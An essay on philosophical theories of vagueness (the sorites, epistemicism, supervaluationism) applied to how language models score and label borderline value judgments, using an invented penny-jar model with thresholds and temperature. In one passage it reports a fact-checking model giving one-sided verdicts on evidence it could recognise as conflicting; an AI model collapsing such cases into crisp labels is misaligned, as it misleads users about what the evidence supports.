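# Theories of vagueness and the value concepts that neural networks learn

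## Borderline cases, the heap argument and how a network applies a word

In philosophy and linguistics, a word is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. The stock examples are "tall", "bald" and "heap". A seven-foot man is tall and a five-foot man is not, but a six-foot man, the example in Baima's *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism* (2014), is hard to classify. Value predicates, words such as "permissible", "cruel", "fair" and "harmful" that evaluate what they apply to, also have borderline cases. Philosophers have argued about vagueness since the fourth century BC and still disagree about what a borderline case is.

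Vagueness is now also a topic in machine learning. A neural network learns to apply words from examples rather than definitions, and people increasingly let networks decide unclear cases. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of an Iowa school district that in 2023 had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and asked ChatGPT about its catalogue instead of reading the books. A learned concept is whatever in a trained network governs how it applies a word. Do philosophers' theories of vagueness describe anything about learned concepts, and does a concept learned from examples avoid the problems of explicit definitions? Both questions depend on some older distinctions and on how a network produces an answer.

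### What vagueness is not

Many cases are unclear only because nobody has investigated them enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if doubt remains, consult a weight-for-height chart. He is a borderline case relative to a method, and a better method may settle the matter. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible inquiry would settle. Charles Sanders Peirce meant this kind in 1902 when he attributed the uncertainty to the speaker's unsettled habits of language, not to the interpreter's ignorance. Some philosophers hold that vagueness is a form of ignorance, but one that no measurement could remove.

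Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring, of any age, or a young person, and a speaker who has caused confusion can say which sense they meant. But that doesn't settle whether a particular fifteen-year-old is a child in the sense of a young person. A speaker who intends "child" to mean "anyone under eighteen" is giving the word a new use for a special purpose, not changing its literal meaning. "Child" is also general, since it covers both boys and girls, but a general term need not be vague. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases.

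The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates vagueness from ambiguity less firmly. It classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which one word has many precise readings that differ only slightly, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". The disagreement is partly over a label, but there is still a practical difference, because a speaker can choose between the two senses of "child" and ordinarily has no view on whether to draw the line at 185 or 186 cm. "Harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that even after someone has settled on emotional harm, it often remains indeterminate whether a given case counts. A prompt that spells out the intended sense removes the ambiguity but not the vagueness.

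Higher-order vagueness is vagueness in the boundary between clear and borderline cases. For example, twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. A theory that puts a third category between "heap" and "not a heap" therefore has to explain two boundaries instead of one.

### The heap argument

What makes vagueness a problem, and more than an inconvenience, is an argument usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Greek for "heap" is *soros*, hence the name "sorites". In its conditional form it runs:

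- 1 grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- If 1 grain does not make a heap, then 2 grains do not.
- If 2 grains do not make a heap, then 3 grains do not.
- And so on, up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then 1,000,000 grains do not.
- Therefore 1,000,000 grains do not make a heap.

The argument's only rule of inference is modus ponens, which takes one from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", and it uses the rule 999,999 times. Each conditional seems true because "heap" seems tolerant in the sense Crispin Wright introduced in the 1970s, meaning that a tiny change never alters whether the word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that the argument also needs a sorites series. The cases must be ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as the number of grains. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the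 word must be true of the case at one end and false of the case at the other.

George Boolos observed that the general tolerance premise, "for every n, if n grains do not make a heap then n + 1 do not", implies many plausible conditionals but also the ludicrous one that if 1 grain does not make a heap then a million do not. This is a good reason to reject the premise, but rejecting it means accepting its negation. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "death for the induction step is life for its negation", and in classical logic that negation is the claim that for some n, n grains do not make a heap and n + 1 grains do.

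A second form of the argument reaches that claim without mentioning tolerance. A million grains make a heap, and a single grain does not. Any non-empty set of positive whole numbers has a smallest member, so there is a smallest number of grains, k, that makes a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of k grains therefore leaves k − 1 grains, which do not make a heap. Both premises are beyond dispute, and every mathematician uses the principle behind the reasoning. Yet tolerance rules out the conclusion, so anyone competent with the word seems both obliged to draw a line and forbidden to draw one.

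Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler, both writing in 1979, accepted the conclusion of the conditional argument and held that nothing is a heap. But the argument also runs downwards, from the premise that a million grains make a heap to the conclusion that one grain does, and accepting every such argument leads to contradictions everywhere. Unger and Wheeler therefore had to accept the arguments that deny heaps and reject the ones that affirm them, which meant saying that "heap", "bald" and "rich" are true of nothing. Frege and Russell held that logic applies only to a precise language and that vague words fall outside it. This view avoids the paradox, but it also leaves almost every argument that people have outside mathematics without a logic. Another response is to reject the reasoning, but anyone who does so must explain why modus ponens works everywhere else.

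Most philosophers reject at least one of the conditionals, or say that it falls short of being true, and then have to decide whether there is a last heap. Accepting that there is one means that our loose use of "heap" somehow fixed a boundary to the exact grain. Rejecting it means giving up some piece of classical logic. The main theories differ over which of these consequences to accept. Epistemicists accept that there is a last heap and say that nobody can know which it is. Supervaluationists also accept that there is a last heap, but hold that no statement giving its exact number of grains is true. Degree theorists hold that "this is a heap" can be partly true, so that conditionals in the middle of the series fall slightly short of full truth and the shortfalls add up.

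### A jar of pennies

Baima applies the heap argument to value predicates. A community keeps a jar of 5,000 pennies so that people who need change can take a few. Taking one penny is permissible. If taking one is permissible then so is taking two, and if two then three, and so on, until it is permissible to empty the jar. In Baima's diagram, taking two pennies or fewer is clearly not wrong, taking 3,000 or more is clearly wrong, and everything in between is borderline.

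Some doubts about the jar have nothing to do with vagueness. We may not know whether somebody took 40 pennies or 400, which we could settle by counting, or whether "permissible" means allowed by the rules of the house or morally all right, which depends on the sense the speaker intends. Even after settling both, there will still be some middling number of pennies for which we could not say whether taking them is permissible.

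The argument's conclusion is harder to accept here than in the case of heaps. A person could perhaps get through life believing that there are no heaps. But Baima uses "permissible" and "wrong" as negations of each other, so if no act of taking is wrong, every such act is permissible, including the one that leaves the jar empty. Unger and Wheeler's response, saying that the word applies to nothing, therefore can't be used for both words at once, and using it for either one has consequences for what people may do.

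### From text to score to verdict

A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the steps in *Speech and Language Processing*. The network computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in an enormous body of text. Later stages add examples of instructions properly followed, and pairs of answers marked with the one people preferred. The training text no doubt includes dictionaries, but nobody has to enter a rule for "permissible" at any stage.

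To make such a model classify something, one gives it a text that stops just before the answer and compares the candidates for the next token. Jurafsky and Martin's example is a prompt that asks for the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", where the next token could be "positive" or "negative". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) applies the same method to value words. For example, "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" may continue with "justified" or "wrong".

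For yes-or-no questions there is a standard way to turn the probabilities into one number between 0 and 1, the score. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probability of the tokens that amount to "yes", do the same for "no", and compute

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

The division discards every other continuation, so a model that was most likely to write "it depends" still receives a score, computed from the little probability left for "yes" and "no".

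Suppose now that somebody asks a model whether taking n pennies from the jar is permissible, and that its score for "yes" is

s(n) = 1 / (1 + e^((n − 200.5)/40)).

The numbers are invented, and they make the model much stricter than Baima's diagram would suggest. The score is about 0.92 at 100 pennies, 0.73 at 160 and 0.08 at 300. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the S-shape to the mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1907 called questions about heaps "badly put" if they required a yes or a no, and replaced the sudden step between the two answers with a smooth curve of probabilities.

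One penny changes this score by at most 1/160, or 0.00625, because the slope of the curve is s(1 − s)/40 in size, which is greatest when s is one half. This is close to what tolerance seemed to require, but not the same, since each penny does lower the score a little.

The simplest way to turn the score into a verdict is to set a threshold and output "permissible" whenever the score is above it. A threshold of 0.5 amounts to picking the more likely of the two answers, which Jurafsky and Martin call greedy decoding. The score is 0.503 at 200 pennies and 0.497 at 201, so the verdict changes from "permissible" to "not permissible" between them. Any fixed rule that outputs "permissible" for one penny and "not permissible" for 5,000 must have a cutoff somewhere, by the same reasoning that led to the last heap. That conclusion is astonishing for heaps, but anyone could confirm it for the model's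 verdicts by asking the model 5,000 questions.

Where the cutoff falls depends on the threshold as much as on the model. At a threshold of 0.9, the verdict changes between 112 and 113 pennies; at 0.1, it changes between 288 and 289. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that, for classifiers in general, the choice of threshold depends partly on how serious the different errors are. Someone who would rather forbid a harmless act than excuse a theft will set it high.

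Chatbots mostly sample instead, which means they draw the next token at random according to its probability. Asked a hundred times about 160 pennies, the invented model would answer "permissible" about 73 times. Sampling gives no cutoff, since the model would answer "permissible" at almost exactly the same rate for 200 pennies as for 201. Philosophers sometimes present the heap argument as a forced march, in which a speaker has to give a verdict on every case in the series, in order. If the model did this for the whole jar, with a fresh draw at each number, it would switch verdicts about eighty times on average.

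A setting called temperature allows behavior between these two procedures. The software divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature makes the more likely answer even more likely. In the penny example, dividing the logits by a temperature T changes the 40 in the formula to 40T.

| Pennies taken | Score (temperature 1) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
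| 100 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 160 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.503 | 0.506 | 0.531 |
| 201 | 0.497 | 0.494 | 0.469 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the curve turns into a step, and the output changes only between 200 and 201 pennies. Taking a majority over repeated samples has a similar effect. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), an experiment on whether models act on their own moral judgments, ran each decision 32 times. At 160 pennies, 32 draws would yield a majority for "permissible" more than 99 times in 100, although any single draw goes the other way about one time in four. So whether a single penny can matter to the output depends largely on the temperature and number of samples the operator chooses.

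Real scores are often less graded than the invented ones. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked models whether the conduct in moral scenarios was acceptable, and the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the benchmark examples. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) took yes-or-no decisions from models about records in an agent's memory, and found that some models gave probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that no threshold could be usefully tuned. Both papers therefore used log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which separates scores that would all round to 1. On that scale the penny curve is a straight line, and every penny lowers the log-odds by 0.025. The curve is steep around 200 only when the scores are converted back to probabilities.

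Models that reason in writing before they answer present a further difficulty. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had models write out their reasoning as they checked claims against evidence, then measured the probability of the verdict word. The median probability was 1.000, because the written reasoning had already settled the verdict and the last word only repeated it. Xu also ran the same open-weight model with the same prompts through two hosting services, with random sampling switched off, and the verdicts agreed on only 217 of 279 claims. A cutoff found in a model's output may therefore depend partly on the system that runs the model.

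### Four things a theory might explain

The invented model's output has a cutoff between 200 and 201. It doesn't follow that "permissible" has one too, that the network represents one, or that 200 is the right limit. A theory of vagueness might be about what the word means, what the network represents, what it outputs, or what it ought to output.

The output is the easiest to study, but it is weak evidence of what the word means. Changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the model's cutoff by 88 pennies, but it doesn't change the word's meaning in English. Epistemicism, supervaluationism and degree theories began as accounts of meaning, so any claim that one of them also fits a network's outputs needs separate support.

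A network represents things in its internal activity, the long lists of numbers that it computes on the way to an answer. Gulati and Wunder call the verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the score, and they treat the score as only one projection of a richer internal state. To show that the difference matters, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal activity as input, to predict whether a model's answers to mathematics problems were correct. When only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, the probe caught more of the errors than the model's own score did for all six combinations of model and problem set, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points.

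A network can also represent a distinction that hardly affects its answers. Liga and colleagues found that 14 models could usually tell whether a short phrase raised a matter of morality, etiquette or prudence, matching human annotators 81 to 92% of the time. When they removed the internal trace of this distinction from eight of the models, the preference for the morally better version of a phrase weakened by only 2 to 11% in seven of them. These results do not yet show how a network represents a borderline case. Shi trained probes that perfectly separated permissive from prohibitive examples on benchmark scenarios, but the examples had only those two labels, so the result leaves open whether the network represents the cases in between as distinct from either.

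What a model should output is a question about conduct that facts about meaning do not settle alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues count it as a harm when a model forces a borderline case into a crisp label, because the person who asked never learns that the case was borderline. A model may do this even when a better answer is available. The fact-checking models that Xu studied could return "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways, yet GPT-5.6 Terra returned a one-sided verdict on 44 claims labelled "conflicting". When Xu asked it afresh whether the evidence was two-sided, it said so for 29 of them. Mixed evidence is not vagueness, but a model could just as easily recognise that the jar is a borderline case and still give it a crisp label.

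Even if the epistemicists are right and the largest permissible number of pennies is 187, a model shouldn't announce 187, because on their theory nobody could know it. If there is no such number, whoever looks after the jar may still do well to post a limit of 20. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judge a stipulated line like this by whether it is simple, useful and consistent with most of the clear cases, not by whether it is true.

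## Epistemicism and the unknowable sharp boundary

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have exact cutoffs which nobody can locate. Its best-known defender is the Oxford logician Timothy Williamson, whose book *Vagueness* appeared in 1994. Most people find the view incredible at first. Wright (1995) wrote in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that its defenders must make it credible that the cutoffs exist and explain why nobody can locate one, or even has a clear idea of what locating one would involve.

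### The case for a cutoff

Williamson believes in cutoffs mainly because they follow from classical logic. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, for example "either this is a heap or it isn't", and the account of truth usually paired with it includes bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. In an essay for general readers, Williamson (2016) calls this logic "well-tested, simple and powerful", and describes the logics that other philosophers designed for vague words as attempts to fix something that isn't broken.

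Williamson also argues that nobody can deny bivalence without contradiction. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, lists the two principles about truth that the argument needs, both of which look like platitudes. If an utterance says that P, then it is true if and only if P, and it is false if and only if not P. Suppose, then, that "taking 190 pennies is permissible" is neither true nor false. Since the utterance isn't true, taking 190 pennies is not permissible. Since it isn't false, it is not the case that taking 190 pennies is not permissible. This is a contradiction, so anyone who wants a gap between truth and falsity has to give up one of the principles.

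Either taking 190 pennies is permissible or it isn't. We don't know that it is, and we don't know that it isn't, so there is something we don't know. Dorr points out that this argument needs only excluded middle and no claim about truth, so it is a problem even for philosophers who give up bivalence but keep excluded middle, as supervaluationists do.

Another of Williamson's arguments is less convincing. He imagines several omniscient, co-operative speakers who are told to say "yes" if and only if the thing in front of them is a heap. If each follows this instruction, they must all agree, so as someone removes grains one at a time, they must all stop saying "yes" at the same grain. Dorr replies that if it is indeterminate whether the thing is a heap, it is also indeterminate whether a speaker who says "yes" has followed the instruction, and there is no reason to expect co-operative speakers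 to answer alike. The argument works only for someone who already accepts that there is a fact about whether the thing is a heap.

### From use to meaning

Logic alone implies that there is a cutoff somewhere, but it doesn't explain why the cutoff for "permissible" should fall after 187 pennies rather than 188. Williamson answers that the community's use of the word determines where it falls. He assumes that meaning supervenes on use, so two communities that use a word in exactly the same way must mean the same thing by it. *The End of Vagueness* (Kerr and Scharp, 2022) quotes the passages of his book in which he denies that any algorithm leads from use to meaning.

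Williamson rejects drawing the line where a majority of English speakers would stop answering "permissible" as the number of pennies changes, or where their answers would stop being unanimous, because speakers make mistakes. People misjudge how large a man is, or how large men normally are, and these errors can be systematic, so a count of the people who call him "thin" includes their errors. Counting only the answers that people would give with perfect information doesn't help. Ordinary speakers couldn't handle that many measurements, and a speaker who could might already know whether the man was thin, which is what the count was meant to establish. Williamson writes that, for all we know, meaning depends on use "in an unsurveyably chaotic way".

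This is a good argument against two particular algorithms, but it doesn't rule out others. Kerr and Scharp fairly complain that Williamson repeats the general claim without arguing for it.

He does say that when use is evenly balanced, falsity is the default, because an utterance that use fails to make true is not true, and is therefore false. This rule causes a problem if, like Baima, one treats "permissible" and "wrong" as negations of each other. Suppose use is evenly balanced over taking 190 pennies. Then "taking 190 is permissible" is false by default, which makes the act wrong, but "taking 190 is wrong" is also false by default, which makes it permissible. An epistemicist has to say which word is basic, and whether one may take 190 pennies then depends on that choice. Dorr raises a similar doubt about names, suggesting that our use of "Kilimanjaro" might relate us in exactly the same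 way to two things it could name.

According to Weatherson, epistemicists owe an account of how "rich" could get a precise meaning from imprecise use, and Williamson has not fully supplied one. But Weatherson, who is not an epistemicist, adds that others must also explain how use generates content.

### The margin for error

Williamson explains our ignorance with a general claim about knowledge. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he writes that knowledge requires "safety from error", meaning that one knows something only if one could not easily have been wrong. Suppose someone looks at a jar of exactly 3,000 pennies and judges that it holds at least 3,000. The judgment is true, but a jar of 2,999 would have looked the same and prompted the same judgment, so the person was lucky and didn't know.

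In this form the idea doesn't explain vagueness. If 100 grains can make a heap, then that is a necessary truth, as Dorr notes, and there is no nearby situation in which it is false. Williamson therefore holds the world fixed and varies the language. Jack's scalp could be exactly as it is while people used "bald" in a very slightly more demanding way, and then the sentence "Jack is bald" might be false where it is in fact true. Applied to the jar, the argument runs:

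1. Suppose that taking 187 pennies is permissible and taking 188 is not, as we use the word.
2. That cutoff depends on how the whole community uses "permissible". If some speakers had been slightly stricter, it would have been lower, at 180 for example.
3. Nobody would have noticed the difference. Someone who now judges "taking 187 pennies is permissible" would have made the same judgment in the same words.
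4. With the meaning that those words would then have had, the judgment would have been false.
5. A judgment is knowledge only if it would have been true in every close case in which the person made it.
6. So nobody who judges that taking 187 pennies is permissible knows it, although it is true.

The same goes for other numbers near the cutoff. Suppose small differences in use could have moved it by up to 30 pennies in either direction. Then people can know that taking 157 pennies or fewer is permissible and that taking 218 or more isn't, but they can't know whether taking any of the 60 numbers in between is permissible. So they can't know of any two neighbouring numbers that one is permissible and the other isn't. That would explain why there seems to be no cutoff even if there is one.

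Williamson (1997) says in *Précis of 'Vagueness'* that the explanation also predicts higher-order vagueness. Knowing that one knows requires a second margin. With the same 30-penny margin, people know that taking 150 pennies is permissible, but they can know that they know it only at 127 or below. So they can't locate the edge of the borderline region or the cutoff itself.

Critics have attacked the argument at several points. Ray (2004), in *Williamson's master argument on vagueness*, argues that it doesn't explain our ignorance and rests on a controversial assumption that Williamson never justifies. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, describes cases of inexact knowledge where the argument for a margin fails because the quantity in question is the same in all the close cases. If the cutoff for "permissible" could not easily have been anywhere else, step 2 is false. Dorr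 asks whether we have some way of forming beliefs about a borderline case that would have changed along with the meaning of the word, which would make step 3 false. An ordinary speaker hears only a tiny part of what other people say, so it is hard to think of such a method for them. A network that learns from a large share of everything people have written is a more promising candidate.

### Whose cutoff a network has

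The invented model in the penny jar example changes its verdict between 200 and 201 pennies. If the verdict changes only once, thirteen questions are enough to find the cutoff, since each answer halves the remaining range. The weights stay the same between questions, so the cutoff is a fixed quantity of the sort Mahtani describes, and no margin for error stops an investigator from knowing it. Epistemicists can accept all this, because the ignorance they describe concerns the meaning of the word.

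Suppose that the developer trains the model again on the same text, from a different random starting point, and that this time the last permissible number is 188. The two networks' scores differ by less than 0.075 at every number of pennies. At 195 pennies, for example, the first network's score is 0.53 and the second's is 0.46. But they give opposite verdicts on the twelve numbers from 189 to 200. What would make either network's verdicts right?

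If each verdict reports only how its own network uses the word, both are right and they do not conflict. But 200 may not be the cutoff of the first network's own concept. Williamson writes that what a person means by "thin" depends on the whole of their use, not solely on what they would say in their present mood. A network's use likewise includes its answers to every other way of asking about the jar. Strictly, 200 is the cutoff for one network with one prompt and one threshold. How much the answers differ in real models has to be measured.

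The networks' verdicts may instead be about the word as the community uses it. *Can vagueness cut out at any order* describes Williamson's view that our use of a language fixes a single correct, sharp interpretation of it. On this view, at most one of the networks can be right. If the true limit is 187, the second network is wrong by one penny and the first by thirteen, but nobody could know this.

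Training doesn't steer a network toward 187 in particular. It rewards the network for predicting what people write, so if 53% of the people who discuss taking 195 pennies call it permissible, the ideal score is 0.53. A threshold of 0.5 then puts the cutoff where majority assent ends, and a threshold close to 1 puts it near where unanimous assent ends. Williamson considers and rejects both of these lines. Later training on the answers people prefer changes whose approval counts, but it still fits the network to approval.

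On Dorr's question, if people had used "permissible" more strictly, the training text would have been different, and the network's verdicts would probably have been stricter too. That is an advantage over a human speaker. But the second training run moved the cutoff by twelve pennies with no change in anyone's use, so a single network doesn't follow the community's use closely enough for its verdicts to count as knowledge of a cutoff to the penny. A developer could get a stable number by averaging over hundreds of runs, but that number would be a fact about the text and the training method. Somebody would still have to show that the method gets from use to meaning correctly.

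If morality, rather than usage, determines what "permissible" applies to, the whole community could be wrong about where the boundary lies, and a perfect model of the community's usage would then be wrong too.

### Could machines find the boundary?

Kerr and Scharp, who are not epistemicists themselves, think our ignorance of the boundary may be curable. They take "we cannot know" to mean that people lack the technical means to know, as they now lack the means to travel to another solar system. Williamson leaves a similar possibility open. He writes that he has no special reason either to assert or to deny that a being with far greater cognitive powers could know whether a borderline case of "thin" is thin.

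They find four obstacles to knowledge in his book:

- Nobody knows the overall pattern of a word's use.
- The pattern is slightly different in nearby possible situations, as in the margin-for-error argument.
- Nobody knows how the pattern determines a meaning.
- The pattern includes people's mistakes.

They answer that large-scale data collection can remedy our ignorance of the pattern. Companies such as Google and Facebook record what people say and do so that advertisers can predict and influence them, a business model that Shoshana Zuboff and others call surveillance capitalism. When Williamson was writing, it was safe to assume that nobody could survey the use of a word. Machine learning can now sort through enormous records, and a researcher needs only enough of them to generalise about the rest. This reply is convincing, and the amount of text used to train current language models makes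 it more so.

Kerr and Scharp use linguistics to address the other obstacles. Linguists test theories of meaning mainly against speakers' judgments about which sentences entail, contradict or mean the same as others. For instance, "he buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight" entails "he buttered the bread in the kitchen", and a theory of their meaning has to account for that. If facts of this kind determine meaning, we already know how use determines it, because semantic theories describe the relation. Meanings would also be hard to shift. To change them, a community would have to do something as strange as accept "Heather broke the window" but reject "the window broke", and a few slightly stricter speakers would make no difference. Mistakes would not change meanings either, since people who take some windows for doors still accept the same entailments.

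These facts are too few to pick out a number. Speakers agree that if taking 200 pennies is permissible then so is taking 100, and that no act is both permissible and not permissible. A cutoff at 187 fits those judgments as well as one at 188. Kerr and Scharp consider a similar objection, that semantic theories provide knowledge of logical form but not of where a word's boundary lies. They reply that such theories do assign words determinate extensions (the sets of things they apply to) and that the burden of proof is on the epistemicist. But a theory can assign "bald" a set of people without specifying who is in it. Kerr and Scharp also count speakers' patterns of classification as relevant, and those could help to pick out a number. But if classifications count in that much detail, so do speakers' mistakes and the small differences between speakers, which raise the same obstacles as before.

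Kerr and Scharp also imagine someone pointing a phone at a wall and asking an app called the "Ultimate Dictionary" whether the wall is mauve. The app answers that it is lavender. It might consist of a language program, a large collection of classifiers, or a program that devises theories from data, as one algorithm inferred equations of motion from the positions and velocities of objects. No such app existed in 2022. Chatbots now accept photographs and will answer the question about the wall, but it remains unclear whether their answers in borderline cases are knowledge.

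We can't settle that from a classifier's accuracy. They argue that if people recognise photos of cats correctly 90% of the time and an algorithm does so 95% of the time, we can learn from the algorithm which photos "photo with a cat" applies to. But to calculate the 95%, somebody had to know which photos contained cats. We have no such knowledge for a shade between mauve and lavender, and networks with cutoffs at 188 and 200 could both classify every clear case correctly.

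The same difficulty affects Kerr and Scharp's example from botany. Experts know the genetics and biochemistry of a certain plant but can't classify it, because they don't know enough about how people use "orchid". An algorithm trained on experts' classifications then correctly predicts that the plant is an orchid, and "orchid" becomes less vague. Settling the matter with a genetic test instead would have been ordinary science and would not have affected the word's vagueness. Kerr and Scharp allow that if a botanist had mislabelled an orchid, the algorithm would have repeated the mistake. The plant would still have been an orchid, so the word's meaning is not as fragile as Williamson supposes. But this also means that a classifier reproduces errors in the classifications it was trained on, and a user can't tell which of its answers contain them.

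If machines could find the sharp boundaries of vague words, Williamson's theory would imply that vagueness had ended, because it says vagueness requires ignorance that we can't overcome. Kerr and Scharp prefer to say that his theory is false and that a weaker one, "technological epistemicism", may be true. On this view, vague words have sharp boundaries and vagueness is ignorance of them, but the ignorance shrinks as data and methods improve. They don't claim to know that this holds for all vagueness. They think it more plausible that some borderline cases of "red" are unclear because we lack information about use, while others are unclear because use leaves them open or because the world is indeterminate. Better technology would then help only where the information exists and we lack it.

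An epistemicist could add that an app of this kind would change the boundary it was supposed to measure. If everyone deferred to it about "lavender", people would begin to use the word in line with the app's answers. Since use fixes meaning, the boundary would then move to match those answers, and they would become true.

Kerr and Scharp doubt that people would accept the app's answers without reasons. A speaker whom the app corrects might give in, dismiss the correction, or insist that the wall ought to count as mauve, but might also ask why it doesn't. Without an explanation, many people won't believe the app, and on most accounts knowledge requires belief. Kerr and Scharp suggest explaining the answers with methods such as SHAP, which calculates how much each feature of the input contributed to a prediction. For a plant classifier, the explanation might be the narrowness of the leaves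 and the colour of the flowers.

Such an explanation may persuade someone about a clear case, but it does little to justify where a boundary falls. If a user asks why 201 pennies is too many, the explanation will be based on the number of pennies, which has almost the same weight in the explanation of why 200 is acceptable. The verdicts differ only because the operator's threshold lies between the two scores, and a user who learned this would have good reason not to accept the boundary.

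### A categoriser that moves its own boundary

In *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals*, Baumgaertner suggests that the boundaries of our categories could be sharp and we would still fail to find them, because looking for a boundary moves it. This account explains our ignorance without appealing to how the community uses words.

The argument uses two imaginary systems that classify people as middle-aged. Each starts with the ages 40, 47 and 50 and accepts anyone from five years below the lowest stored age to five years above the highest, so from 35 to 55. One system, Waste, forgets each result. The other, Recycle, adds each age it accepts to its list, so after accepting a 53-year-old it will accept people up to 58. Recycle copes better when its surroundings change. Engineers who built football-playing robots found that fixed colour categories failed when the lighting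 changed, and robots did better when they kept recalculating their categories.

Baumgaertner proves that this flexibility limits how precisely Recycle can locate its own boundary. If even the smallest update moves the boundary by at least one step on the scale being searched, nobody can locate the boundary to within one step. That would require a "yes" for one case and a "no" for its neighbour. But a case right beside the boundary triggers an update, and a "yes" pushes the boundary outwards by at least one step, which brings the neighbour inside. If one starts with the neighbour and gets a "no", the boundary moves inwards and leaves the original case outside.

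A version of Recycle that stores the ages 46, 48 and 50 with a margin of one year accepts people up to age 51. Testing it at 51 gives "yes" and adds 51 to the list. The system then accepts 52 as well, and the lowest age it rejects is 53. On a scale of decades, the boundary is still easy to find, because each update moves it by less than a decade. If a category never updates, one can locate its boundary as precisely as one likes.

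Baumgaertner doesn't claim to have shown that our boundaries are sharp, and his model is about how we classify things, not what words mean. He expects that a chimpanzee would be no better than we are at picking the first ripe banana in a finely graded row. To support the idea that people resemble Recycle, he cites Diana Raffman's suggestion that people going through a series of colour patches switch at a different place when they go from red to orange than when they go from orange to red.

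A neural network with fixed weights and a fresh conversation for each question is like Waste. Its answer about 200 pennies can't affect its answer about 201, so the thirteen questions will find its cutoff. Within one conversation it may be more like Recycle, because it computes each answer from text that includes its earlier answers. A model that has just called 200 pennies permissible may be more likely to call 201 permissible, and if each answer near the cutoff moved the cutoff by a penny or more, no one could find two neighbouring numbers that get different verdicts.

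But the proof assumes that both tests run one after the other on a single system that can't be reset, as is true of people. An investigator testing a network can instead start a new conversation, or put the two questions to identical copies of the network at the same time. Even if a developer regularly retrained the network on its own past conversations, it could still be reset as long as the developer kept a copy of each version. So Baumgaertner may well have explained why people can't find their own boundaries, but the proof applies to a network only if the investigator stays within one conversation.

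### Tolerance with exceptions

Epistemicists hold that a single penny can make the difference between a permissible and an impermissible act. Many philosophers object that anyone who understands the word "permissible" can see that this is false. Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, replies that it seems false because people constantly use the rule of thumb that small changes don't matter. For example, if we are told that Mary was in London when a man whistled at her, and that she took a step towards him and slapped him, we assume that she was still in London when she slapped him. The rule is usually right, but it can fail, since a single step can take someone out of London. We stop relying on it when we know that a boundary is near, as we do with precise words. We usually get no such warning with vague words, so we keep applying the rule where it is unreliable.

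Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, thinks epistemicists concede too much here and can accept tolerance in the form people find obvious. "Speeds a tiny bit different than a fast one are still fast" is a generic statement, like "dogs bark", which one silent dog doesn't refute. We can't picture a car going exactly 0.01 miles per hour faster, only a car going a little faster, and a handful of imagined cases can't support a rule without exceptions. The heap argument needs such a rule, because otherwise any of its steps might be an exception. The point about imagination is weaker for the jar, since anyone can picture one more penny, but the point about exceptions still applies.

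Watson denies that vague words have a sharp borderline, while keeping the claim that every statement is true or false. An analogy is wallpaper that fades from black to white and is printed entirely in tiny black and white dots. Every point is either black or white, but no line has only black on one side and only white on the other. Watson argues that because people use a vague word erratically in the middle of the range, we should expect the cases to which it applies to be scattered there in the same way.

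Watson explains what would settle each case by imagining an ideal jury of competent speakers who know all the facts. A statement is false if the jurors agree that it is false, and true otherwise. This makes truth the default, where Williamson made falsity the default, but it raises a similar difficulty. If the jurors are split on whether "he is old" is false, they will presumably also be split on whether "he is not old" is false, and then both statements come out true. The rule needs some restriction to prevent this.

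Scattering is also less attractive for pennies than for wallpaper. The jar holds a finite number, so there is still a largest number that it is permissible to take, however irregular the pattern below it. The pattern might also make it permissible to take 189 pennies but not 188. Watson can defend such reversals for "bald", where the arrangement of the hair matters as well as the amount. But it is very hard to believe that, with the same jar and the same need for change, taking one more penny could turn an impermissible act into a permissible one, and most people would sooner accept a sharp cutoff.

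A network's verdict, however, could easily switch more than once. Its training doesn't guarantee that the score falls with every additional penny, so a real model might output "permissible" at 189, "not permissible" at 190 and "permissible" again at 191. The thirteen-question search would then find one change of verdict and could miss the others. An investigator would have to ask about every number in the range to establish that a network has a single cutoff.

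## Supervaluationism and the many acceptable boundaries

If one network has a cutoff at 188 pennies and another at 200, epistemicists hold that at most one cutoff can be correct. Supervaluationists think that the way people use a word settles the clear cases and leaves the others open. If so, both cutoffs may be acceptable, and no hidden fact makes one of them wrong.

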